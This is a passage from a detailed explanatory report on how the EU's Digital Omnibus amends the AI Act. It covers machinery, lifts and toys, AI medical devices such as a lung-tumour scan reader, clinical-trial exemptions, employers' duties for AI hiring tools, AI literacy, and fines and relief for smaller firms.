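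The Commission also has some freedom over the content, because it decides which of the AI Act's requirements are "relevant" and how to reflect them. Some requirements won't fit easily into an annex about designing and building machines. For example, a company must report serious accidents, which may happen years after it built a robot.

Parliament and the Council can each object to a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period, but they cannot amend it. Parliament could block requirements it considered too weak, but machinery would then have no new AI requirements until the Commission produced a replacement.

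Even a strong delegated act may leave out the duties of deployers. Article 26 would have required a factory using the robot to oversee its AI and keep its logs, but it is not among the provisions that the Commission must reflect in the act. General workplace safety law still applies to the factory.

Each member state sets its own penalties under the Machinery Regulation, so the AI Act's common caps on fines will not apply. This supports industriAll Europe's warning that enforcement will become more fragmented.

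The new rules could be stricter for older designs. Article 111(2) of the AI Act lets a provider keep selling identical copies of an older system without meeting the high-risk rules, but EU product law normally applies new requirements to every unit sold after those requirements take effect. Unless the Commission adds a similar exemption, a company that designed a robot in 2027 may have to update it before selling more units after August 2028.

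According to Ståhl and Romani, the Commission had started work on the machinery changes by August 2026. They want the Commission to finish well before the deadline and publish a timetable showing how it will carry over each safeguard. Finishing early would also help manufacturers, because the deadline is for applying the requirements, not publishing them, and a late act could leave them only a few months to prepare.

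### Toys, lifts and radio equipment

The AI Act still applies directly to products under the eleven laws left in Section A, but the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular duties. It can do so only if the product law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and the change does not reduce the Act's overall level of protection.

The Commission can limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which cover the technical requirements and most obligations of providers, importers and distributors. It cannot use this power to remove deployers' duties under Article 26. By 2 August 2027 it must adopt delegated acts that specify which systems benefit, which duties it limits, and under what conditions.

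A lift might use an AI system to check whether anyone is caught in its doors. If lift law required an equally thorough assessment of the system's risks, the Commission could waive the matching parts of Article 9 of the AI Act. The lift maker would still have to meet the Act's rules on training data unless lift law had equivalent ones.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to these acts, or six if either extends the period. If the Commission adopts them on the last permitted day, manufacturers might not know the outcome until February 2028, six months before the high-risk rules apply. If the acts are late or blocked, the AI Act applies in full. Missing the deadline would leave lift makers with more duties than intended and robot makers with fewer.

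It is hard to predict how much relief this will bring. If Parliament and the Council are right that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, the Commission should find few duties to lift. Cybersecurity is the clearest overlap, and the Omnibus deals with it separately. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's requirements already counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

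The Commission must also ask the European standards organisations for joint standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law at the same time. These may take time, because recital 21 bases them on harmonised standards for the AI Act, most of which do not exist yet. By 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the two sets of rules for Section A products. These guidelines could help companies sooner, for example by showing a toymaker how to keep one risk assessment instead of two.

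Civil aviation was already in Section B. The Omnibus adds seven articles of the aviation regulation to those under which the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account.

### The campaign over industrial AI

Germany began pressing for changes before the Commission published its proposal. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the government sent Brussels a list of requested changes more than ten pages long in autumn 2025, some of which went well beyond the minor amendments usual in such procedures.

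The campaign became more visible in April 2026 at Hannover Messe, a large industrial trade fair, where business owners appealed to Chancellor Friedrich Merz to stop new regulation (Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry*). Merz argued there that industrial AI needs more freedom than consumer AI because it will raise productivity, save resources and cut costs (Reuters' *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*, 2026).

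This argument is weaker than it looks, because much of the AI that makes factories more productive, such as production-planning software, would not normally have been high-risk. The disputed rules mainly affect systems such as the robot's person detector, where a mistake can injure a worker.

Four days after the speech, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI. Parliament's majority still wanted to move all twelve product laws. Casovan says the Council resisted because it wanted to preserve one framework for AI across all sectors. She adds that more than 40 civil society organisations had also warned that the change could amount to deregulation.

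The unions' main concern was that workers would lose protection. In its letter the day before the deal, industriAll Europe asked for a binding guarantee that changing which rules cover machinery would not reduce that protection. The final law requires "consistent" protection, which gives the unions part of what they wanted, but its effect depends on how the Commission interprets "consistent". Over the summer, industriAll Europe warned that the change matters more as humanoid robots come closer to being used in workplaces.

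Industry has continued to press the EU since the deal. Siemens chief executive Roland Busch said in August that regulation must not slow AI development. He complained that an EU law can take two years to pass, during which AI models may advance six or eight times (trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026)). On 30 November, Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, welcomed a draft EU strategy for industrial AI and called for concrete measures to carry it out.

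The Commission can update technical requirements through delegated acts without waiting for a new law, so Busch's complaint about speed is a reasonable argument for regulating machinery that way, but not for leaving those requirements out.

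## Medical devices and life-sciences AI

Two of the eleven product laws left in Section A cover medical products. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) applies to devices ranging from plasters to pacemakers, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue. Software can be a device under either law. If an AI system is a device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device, the system's provider must meet the AI Act's high-risk rules from 2 August 2028, as well as the device law.

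### Why devices stayed when machinery moved

In recital 42 of the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council justify machinery's move by citing the sector's "specific nature" and possible overlaps between the AI Act and the machinery rules. Device makers could make much the same argument about their own rules, and the Omnibus gives no medical reason for treating devices differently.

Parliament's March position would have moved the MDR and IVDR to Section B along with everything else, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026) sets out. The Council wanted to keep parallel requirements under the AI Act and the device regulations, and its position prevailed, according to the trade association MedTech Europe. Germany's April compromise proposal covered only industrial products.

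Negotiators also knew they would get another chance to decide. The Commission's Omnibus proposal kept all twelve product laws in Section A, but less than four weeks later, on 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate revision of the device regulations that would remove both of them from that section. Parliament and the Council are still working on that revision.

### One scan reader, from design to hospital

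Suppose a company sells software that reads CT scans and marks possible lung tumours for a radiologist.

The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Makers of most class I devices assess their own products, but from class IIa upwards a notified body must take part. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed lung tumour could do either, so the company should expect class IIb or III.

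The scan reader is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act because it is itself a device and needs assessment by a notified body. The Omnibus's new rules on safety components don't help the company, since they apply only to AI that is part of another product. They may help the maker of the CT scanner, but not with AI that sets the radiation dose.

The company may want to try the software in a working hospital before selling it. The AI Act's rules on real-world testing outside regulatory sandboxes previously covered only Annex III systems. The Omnibus extends them to products in Section A of Annex I. The company must still follow any testing rules in device law.

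The company then goes through one combined assessment. Under the MDR, it needs clinical evidence that the software works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The AI Act adds more specific requirements, such as that the training scans represent the patients and equipment the software will encounter, and that a radiologist can understand and override its output. Software trained mostly on images from one brand of scanner might do well in a study at hospitals that use that brand and badly elsewhere. A careful notified body could catch this under the MDR alone, but the AI Act requires it to examine the training data.

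Article 43(3) now also requires an assessment of the company's quality management system under the AI Act. Recital 18 of the Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, lets the company add the AI procedures to the quality system it already runs for device law. The company cannot avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, as some toymakers can, because the MDR offers no such option for devices in these classes.

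Once the software passes, the company signs a single declaration of conformity for both laws and attaches one CE marking. Both laws then require the company to monitor the software in use. If the software misses tumours and patients come to harm, the company reports this only through the MDR's existing incident system. For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits the Act's own reporting duty to breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, such as discrimination against an ethnic group.

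These duties apply if the company first sells the software after the rules start, since the exemption for systems already on the market also covers devices. The MDR lets hospitals make some devices for their own use without a notified body. A hospital that builds its own scan reader may therefore fall outside Article 6(1), even if its software does the same job as the commercial product.

### Who will assess the AI

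A notified body for medical devices needs a further designation to assess AI under the Act. The Omnibus lets existing device bodies start assessing AI before they have it, provided the authority responsible for them has already checked that they are independent of the companies they assess, are organised to stay impartial, have enough staff who understand AI, and keep up with the relevant standards. They must apply for the full designation by 28 January 2028.

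Recital 18 describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would expire about six months before the scan reader has to comply in August 2028, so a company could use it only for an early assessment.

The article itself is less strict. It sets a deadline for applying but has no provision ending the power after that date, so a body still waiting for a decision could reasonably argue that it may continue. A manufacturer would still be taking a risk if it planned a product launch around that argument.

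The Omnibus is also meant to make designation faster. A body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law provides for such a procedure. A body that works under several Section A laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act, and it can reuse documents from earlier designations.

Each application must use a new list of codes to specify which kinds of AI the body can assess. To assess the scan reader, a body would need the code for medical devices and the one for machine learning that processes images and video. If the company added a chatbot that explained the findings to patients, the body would probably also need the generative AI code. The codes should stop a body that knows only image recognition from approving a language model, but they also limit which AI-designated device bodies a company can use.

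Europe has already had trouble finding enough notified bodies for ordinary devices. MedTech Dive reports that a shortage was an early concern under the MDR and IVDR, which took effect in 2021 and 2022. Trevino writes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that the EU extended the transition periods for both laws when the bodies could not handle all the older devices that needed new certificates. The extended periods for diagnostics now end in December 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the risk class.

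The AI rules will therefore start while some of the same bodies are still working through that backlog. This is a good reason to expect delays, but the evidence is indirect. The number of device bodies doesn't show how many employ people who can judge a training set, and that expertise may well be scarcer than general capacity.

### Health systems with an earlier deadline

Some AI used in healthcare is high-risk because Annex III lists its use. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients, systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare, and systems that price health insurance. The high-risk rules apply to them from 2 December 2027, eight months before they apply to the scan reader.

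| System | Why it is or isn't high-risk | Start of high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader for lung tumours | Device that needs a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Software a public health service uses to decide who qualifies for home care | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency triage software that is also a device | Annex III, and usually Annex I as well | Probably 2 December 2027 |
| Software that only books routine appointments | Neither route | None |

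The home-care software usually isn't a medical device, because it is used to decide who is entitled to a service, not to diagnose or treat anyone. Its provider can carry out the conformity assessment itself.

Emergency triage software that uses symptoms and vital signs to recommend how urgently a patient needs treatment is probably both an Annex III system and a device that needs a notified body. In such cases, the Omnibus requires the provider to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but it does not expressly settle which of the two start dates in Article 113 applies.

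It is safer to assume the earlier date applies, because nothing in Article 113 allows a system's second classification to postpone the deadline set by the first. But the provider of triage software would then have to find a notified body with the right AI expertise by the end of 2027, a harder task than the provider of home-care software would face.

The company with the scan reader could run into the same problem if it adds a feature that finds suspected strokes and moves those patients to the front of the queue in an emergency department. Sorting a cancer clinic's routine scans by urgency is unlikely to count as emergency triage, but this feature might, which could bring the company's deadline forward by eight months.

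### Drug discovery and clinical trials

Most AI used to discover drugs falls outside the high-risk rules, and much of it falls outside the Act altogether. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development work on AI before it goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Omnibus left both provisions unchanged.

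A pharmaceutical company's model that proposes new molecules for its chemists to test fits the first exemption well, since the exemption is not limited to universities or non-commercial research. A general-purpose chatbot that the same chemists use to search the literature does not qualify, because its provider did not develop it solely for research. Neither system would normally be high-risk anyway, because Annex I does not list the EU's medicines laws and Annex III does not list drug discovery.

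AI used in clinical trials is harder to classify because it can affect patients. Software that searches hospital records for suitable participants is not on the Annex III list, though data protection law and the rules on clinical trials still apply. If a company builds a scan reader only to measure whether an experimental drug shrinks tumours, it has a good case for the research exemption. It cannot claim that exemption for a commercial scan reader just because a trial also uses the product.

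A research tool is harder to classify when its output determines a participant's treatment, such as the dose of the drug. The tool may then have a medical purpose under the MDR as well as a research one. The AI Act's exemption refers to a "sole purpose", so it arguably does not cover a system that also guides someone's care.

Drug regulators must decide how far to trust evidence produced with AI, whether or not the AI Act applies to the AI system, and they are still at an early stage. Researchers at the European Medicines Agency have published a paper on what regulators need to study about AI across a medicine's life cycle, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

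### The second attempt to move devices out

The Commission's December 2025 proposal covers much more than AI. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) explains that it grew out of an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks in the current device rules. Among other changes, the proposal would end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates and relax the classification of some devices. Trevino puts the estimated savings at more than €3 billion a year. The European Economic and Social Committee (2026), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, welcomed the simplification effort in an opinion adopted by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

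Article 4 of the proposal would move the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B. Providers of AI devices would no longer have to follow the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the Commission would have to take those requirements into account when adopting more detailed rules under the device laws, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*.

Although both moves are to Section B, this obligation is weaker than the one for machinery, which comes with a deadline and a required level of protection.

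Device makers support the move because they think the MDR already regulates AI in medical devices well enough. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. Its maker must already prove that the software is clinically valid and monitor its safety after sale, so the association argues that a separate procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), the technology trade association, also supports the move.

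But the pathology software would go through the same combined assessment as the scan reader. Device makers have a stronger case when they complain that they have to understand two laws and find a notified body qualified under both. The Commission could address some of that complaint with its new power under Article 2(13), though, without moving the device laws. MedTech Europe itself is not fully satisfied with the proposal. Trevino reports that it thinks the drafting doesn't make clear which AI rules would apply.

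Doctors and patient groups have mostly opposed the change. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), in *Proposed amendments to the Commission's Proposal for a targeted revision* (2026), asked legislators to keep devices under the current AI Act regime. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), which urged members of Parliament to reject amendments with a similar effect, warned that AI devices would keep the high-risk label while losing "meaningful high-risk obligations". Its main objection was that safeguards would depend on future delegated acts and standards, with no guarantee of when they would arrive or what they would cover.

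On 15 July 2026, organisations representing consumers, doctors, pharmacists, hospitals, digital rights groups and standards bodies wrote to Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen. Their letter, BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (2026), presents the issue as one of patient safety and public trust in healthcare. The hospitals' representatives supported the letter even though the Act places duties on hospitals that use AI devices. Hospitals also stand to gain from the Act, because they depend on manufacturers to explain what a system can and cannot do.

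Testing companies oppose the move too. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), published as health ministers met on 30 September, warned against letting devices leave the AI Act under cover of the wider reform. TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest here, because the companies it represents earn money from product assessments, but the reform could still reduce outside checks in a way that is easy to miss in the argument over Section A. If the new classification rules moved some diagnostic software into class I, that software would no longer need a notified body and so would no longer be high-risk under Article 6(1), whichever section listed the MDR.

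After the May deal on the Omnibus, the law firm Gleiss Lutz wrote that the exemption for medical devices would not go ahead. This is right about the Omnibus, but the December proposal is separate legislation and is still pending. Taylor Wessing (2026), also a law firm, expected that proposal to become the main forum for deciding how the two sets of rules fit together.

Parliament's lead negotiator on the device reform published a draft report on 1 July with more than 130 amendments. The health committee adopted its position on 3 December, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. TÜV-Verband responded the same day by warning that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, which suggests that the committee did not drop the proposed exemptions. In September, Trevino expected the full Parliament to vote around the new year.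 Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on a common text.

If devices move to Section B before August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to the scan reader, so its maker could save money by waiting. But if the reform stalls or devices stay in Section A, the maker will need a finished assessment by August 2028, from a notified body that many other manufacturers may be trying to book at the same time.

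## Employers using AI in hiring and management

AI in hiring and management falls under point 4 of Annex III, so the high-risk rules for it start on 2 December 2027. The Omnibus delayed the start date but did not change the list of uses, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a survey in which 42% of EU employers used AI for staffing decisions, although nearly half distrusted it for that purpose. "Staffing decisions" is a broad term, and some of these tools would not be high-risk under the AI Act.

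### Which workplace systems are high-risk

Point 4(a) covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including placing targeted job adverts, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Point 4(b) covers AI for decisions on the terms of work, promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring or evaluating workers. The European Commission's draft classification guidelines give more than 30 workplace examples.

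| Task | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising a job | Choosing who sees an advert by age or browsing history | Placing an advert on a relevant website, where every visitor can see it |
| Describing a job | Deciding which qualifications the job needs | Drafting text from qualifications a recruiter has chosen |
| Handling applications | Scoring or ranking applicants | Sorting CV data into a database that recruiters can search |
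| Interviewing | Scoring applicants' answers | Finding a time for the interview |
| Allocating work | Giving the best shifts to workers with the best ratings | Assigning work by availability, location or a forklift permit |
| Monitoring | Rating workers on deliveries per hour | Warning only the worker about a wrongly labelled parcel |
| Promoting | Grading training that decides who can be promoted | Polishing the wording of a manager's finished evaluation |
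| Ending a contract | Closing a worker's account after low ratings | Reminding a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to end |

Some tools in the last column, such as the parcel warning, fall outside Annex III. Others, such as the interview scheduler, fall within it but are exempt under Article 6(3), though their providers must still register them.

A decision about working conditions must also be significant to count. Refusing someone leave or substantially changing their regular hours qualifies, but choosing their desk or lunch break time does not. AI that applicants use themselves, for example to tailor a CV, is outside point 4 because the employer doesn't control it.

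The Commission includes freelancers and platform workers as well as employees. In one of its examples, an online tutoring platform suspends tutors for a month if their score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks in a row, and closes their accounts if the low ratings continue. The Commission treats the closure as a dismissal, even though the tutors have no employment contract, because it ends their work for the platform.

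As with credit scoring, a system whose output materially influences the outcome remains high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. If a recruiter receives 600 applications and reads only the 20 that the software ranks highest, the software has in effect rejected the other 580.

Monitoring is harder to classify because the same equipment can serve several purposes. The Commission excludes AI that employers use only for safety, medical reasons or protecting property, so a shop camera used only to detect theft would be outside point 4(b). The same camera would be high-risk if the shop also used it to measure how fast cashiers work. Workers would struggle to tell from the camera itself whether the shop was measuring their speed.

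### The employer's duties and the vendor's

An employer that buys a high-risk system is its deployer, and the vendor is normally its provider. The European Commission's *Article 26* page, which reproduces the legal text, sets out most of the employer's duties.

| Subject | Vendor | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Writes them | Follows them |
| Human oversight | Builds in ways to understand and override the system | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to do so |
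| Data | Checks the data used to train and test the system | Checks the data it feeds in, where it controls that data |
| Logs | Makes the system record events automatically | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Informing people | Gives the employer information about the system | Tells workers, their representatives and applicants |
| Problems | Corrects the system and reports serious incidents | Monitors the system, suspends it if it presents a risk, and alerts the vendor and the authority |

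The vendor also has to complete the conformity assessment before sale. An employer does not have to repeat that work, but it must make sure that any input data it controls is "sufficiently representative" for the purpose. Suppose a retailer uploads the CVs of its current store managers so that the software can look for similar applicants. If nearly all the managers are men, the CVs may not meet that standard.

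Article 26 requires the person overseeing an AI system to have the authority to do so, which an employer can't satisfy just by naming someone. A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to depart from the software's ranking lacks that authority, however well they understand the software.

The employer must tell workers' representatives and affected workers before it starts using the system at work. It must also tell people, including outside applicants, if the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Neither duty requires the employer to get anyone's consent. Public employers have additional duties, including checking that the system is in the EU database and assessing its effect on fundamental rights.

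Discrimination can also count as a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An employer that finds its software illegally rejecting older applicants would have to tell the vendor immediately, and then the authority. Having to report could discourage some employers from looking closely for discrimination, although they must also monitor the system.

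The European Commission's *Article 86* text lets a person ask an employer to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output if the decision significantly affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 gives the person no right to a new decision. A rejected applicant could learn, for example, that the software scored them low for missing a qualification and that the recruiter relied on the score.

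This right, like the duty to report serious incidents, formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But an applicant who tried to use it now would probably fail, because hiring software does not yet count as high-risk.

The Commission plans separate guidelines on providers' and deployers' duties, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Employers will need them because Article 26 does not specify how much training an overseer must have or how detailed the notice to workers must be.

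### When an employer becomes a provider

An employer that develops its own hiring software and uses it under its own name is a provider from the start. The European Commission's *Article 25* text sets out three cases in which an employer that buys software takes on the vendor's duties, including the conformity assessment. The first is when the employer substantially modifies a high-risk system, for example by adding a personality score to software that ranks CVs. The second is when it gives a system a new high-risk purpose, as a shop would if it used its theft camera to measure cashiers' speed. The third is when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, although a contract can then leave the duties with the vendor.

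The Omnibus specifies the help the original vendor must give, such as technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The camera's vendor could avoid this duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, but a company that sells CV-ranking software could hardly do so, because its product is already high-risk.

### Laws that already apply

The Act's ban on inferring people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025. The Commission applies it to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, including during recruitment. A retailer conducting a video interview therefore can't use software that judges from an applicant's face whether they seem enthusiastic.

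The Commission's guidelines on the ban allow employers to use emotion recognition to train staff if they keep the results from human resources and the results cannot affect the person's job or career. *EU AI Act Explainer Pt. 4 AI at Work* (2025), from the digital rights organisation CDT, objects that the Act contains no such exception and that employers could make the training compulsory.

Data protection law also governs decisions that managers make with AI, as OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) points out. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone. An employer can make them only in limited cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract, and must normally let the person ask for human review and contest the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court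 of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a CV score that an employer relies heavily on.

The GDPR also gives people a right to information about the logic behind these decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an argument that Article 86 of the AI Act may add little in practice because it does not apply where this existing right does. But Article 86 should help where a recruiter sees a score and then makes a real decision of their own, since Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

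Anti-discrimination law applies whether or not the employer uses AI. It covers indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Software that marks down gaps in a CV might disadvantage women who took time off to raise children, and the employer would have to justify that even if it didn't know how the software worked. Indirect discrimination is hard to prove, because a rejected applicant rarely sees how the software scored anyone else.

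Workers' representatives in larger companies have a right to information and consultation on major changes to how work is organised. Some countries go further, such as Germany, where an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. The AI Act expressly allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better than it does, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

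The EU's Platform Work Directive also protects platform workers by requiring a human to decide whether to suspend or close their accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Where that law covers the tutoring platform, its automatic account closures would be illegal, even if the software met the AI Act's requirements.

The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot took effect in August 2026 despite the Omnibus, as the law firm Goodwin stresses in *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The duty falls on the chatbot's provider, so an employer that buys a recruitment chatbot should check that the vendor has included the notice.

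### A retailer that already ranks CVs

Suppose a private retailer has used a vendor's software to rank CVs since early 2026. Recruiters see a score for each applicant and usually invite the top 20 to an interview.

*In December 2026*, the retailer has no high-risk duties under the AI Act. It still has to tell applicants how it uses their data, and it will probably need a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people concerned. It should give recruiters enough time and authority to depart from the ranking, or treat the ranking as an automated decision under the GDPR. It should also compare results for different groups of applicants, and the Omnibus lets it use sensitive data for this where strictly necessary. Depending on the country, the retailer may have to consult its works council or get the council's agreement.

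The AI Act may still require nothing new of the vendor or the retailer in December 2027, because the exemption for systems already on the market covers them both. Only a significant design change made on or after 2 December 2027 ends the exemption, so the vendor could rebuild the software that November and keep it. While the exemption lasts, the retailer has no duties under Article 26, and rejected applicants cannot use Article 86. The retailer should ask the vendor for written evidence of when it first sold this version.

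The exemption ends after a major redesign. If the vendor replaces the ranking model in June 2028 with a large language model that also scores written answers, it must complete a conformity assessment before releasing the new version. Before using the new version, the retailer must inform its workers' representatives and any affected workers, such as staff applying for promotion. The retailer must also appoint competent people to oversee the system, follow the new instructions, check the data it supplies, keep logs, and be ready to explain decisions.

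The retailer might not notice any of this, because vendors often supply hiring software online and can update it overnight. It could take on a full set of legal duties without installing anything. Its contract should require the vendor to give notice of significant changes and say whether the new version complies. If the retailer redesigns the software itself, it will probably become the provider and have to do the conformity assessment too.

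### What the delay costs and saves

Unions object mainly to the loss of protection. In *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections*, published by the Estonian Trade Union Confederation, Isabelle Schömann of the ETUC said that safeguards at work "cannot be thrown under the 'simplification' bulldozer". The deal keeps the safeguards for hiring software, but workers will wait 16 months longer for them, and those assessed by exempt software may never get them.

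Companies argued for the delay because they could not finish their compliance work in time, they said, and only 8 of the 27 member states had named their authorities by March 2026, according to ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence*.

This argument is much stronger for vendors than for employers. A vendor without technical standards may not know how to test its software for bias, but an employer doesn't need a standard to tell applicants that software will rank them. Parliament and the Council could have kept the original date for the duty to inform people and delayed the other duties. Employers would still have faced some uncertainty, because the Commission hasn't finished its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. But telling applicants about a system that turned out not to be high-risk would have done little harm.

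Employment lawyers have advised employers to keep preparing, so the delay gives those who follow the advice more time but spares them little of the work. In April, when the talks had just failed, Angene (2026) advised employers in *The Digital AI Omnibus* to keep working towards the August deadline. After the May deal, Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* recommended putting the transparency duties first and continuing to identify high-risk systems. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* adds that hiring and management tools can also create risks under ordinary employment law.

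Harm to applicants is harder to measure. The Commission explains how bias can arise, for example when software learns from past hiring that favoured one group, but not how often it does. The survey of employers measures how many use AI, not whether it treats applicants fairly. The delayed rules would have required vendors to test for bias and employers to keep logs, so the delay also postpones some of the evidence that could show how much harm occurs.

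Unions also want rights that the AI Act never contained. industriAll Europe calls for workers to be able to challenge and overturn automated decisions. In *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), Finunions calls for workers to have a say before an employer introduces new technology. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that software can comply with data protection law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. They want collective bargaining over its design and introduction, because workers have no real influence if they first hear about a system shortly before it is installed.

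The next opportunity is the Quality Jobs Act, which the Commission hoped to propose in early December 2026 with a chapter on managing workers by algorithm. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains from the technology. Three firms are too few to show that this would work everywhere, but the result gives employers, who may fear that more consultation will slow them down, a reason to try it before the law requires them to.

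## Lighter duties on staff training, smaller firms and sensitive data

The high-risk rules don't apply to employers until December 2027, but the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act already covers every organisation that uses AI in its work. AI literacy means roughly the skills and understanding people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. The Omnibus softened this duty. It also gave smaller firms simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines, and let more companies use sensitive personal data to test for bias.

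### AI literacy

From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who worked with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Act didn't say what level was sufficient, so a retailer that gave its recruiters an hour's training on CV-ranking software could not be sure that was enough.

Under the Commission's proposal, companies would have had no legal obligation to train their staff, and governments would only have encouraged them to do so, according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). Inside Privacy's *Digital Omnibus Package Series* reports that the Commission thought smaller companies in particular would struggle with the training duty.

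The EU's data-protection authorities disagreed. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion adopted on 20 January 2026, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) recommended keeping the duty on companies and adding any new duty on governments alongside it.

The Council followed the Commission's approach, but Parliament wanted to keep a duty on companies and largely succeeded. Under the final text, providers and deployers must take measures to "support the development" of their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

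The old duty already required only a company's best efforts, so this change is smaller than it may seem. The retailer must still take some action, and consider what its recruiters already know, how they use the software and whom it affects. Emailing every employee the same leaflet about chatbots would probably not be enough. But an authority can no longer object just because the recruiters still don't understand the software well enough, and the law sets no minimum amount of training.

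The Act sets no common fines for breaches of Article 4, so penalties mostly depend on national law. However, for systems that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus lets the Office fine breaches of any applicable provision.

The softer wording matters less for high-risk systems, whose overseers will need the competence and training that Article 26 requires.

The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply. It can draw on the EU's existing repository of AI literacy practices, collected through two surveys and described in data.europa.eu's *Helping citizens understand AI*.

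### Relief for smaller firms

The Omnibus takes its size limits from two Commission recommendations. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A small mid-cap is too large to be an SME but has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Companies under common control normally combine their figures, so a ten-person subsidiary of a large technology company is not an SME.

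According to Parliament's draft, reproduced in the European Union's negotiating document, SMEs make up 99.8% of all EU companies. Their share of companies making high-risk AI may be quite different.

The 2024 Act already made some allowances for SMEs. The Commission proposed extending several of them to small mid-caps, so that a growing firm would not suddenly face all the rules for large companies. Parliament and the Council broadly agreed, but did not treat SMEs and small mid-caps identically.

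| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | Already available | New |
| Simplified version of some quality management requirements | New for most; previously only for firms with fewer than ten employees | Not available |
| Lower of the two fine caps | Already applied to all fines | New, but not for prohibited practices |

A smaller firm can provide simplified technical documentation, but only on a form that the Commission must create. The law sets no deadline for creating the form. Notified bodies must accept it.

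The Commission will issue guidelines on which parts of quality management SMEs can simplify. An SME cannot use this option if it has "partner" or "linked" enterprises. A start-up in which a large software company holds a 30% stake would normally be excluded, even if it has only 20 employees.

If the CV screener's provider has 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million, it is a small mid-cap and qualifies for the lower fine caps.

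| Breach | Maximum fine before | Maximum fine now |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million | €35 million |
| High-risk or transparency duties | €15 million | €3 million |
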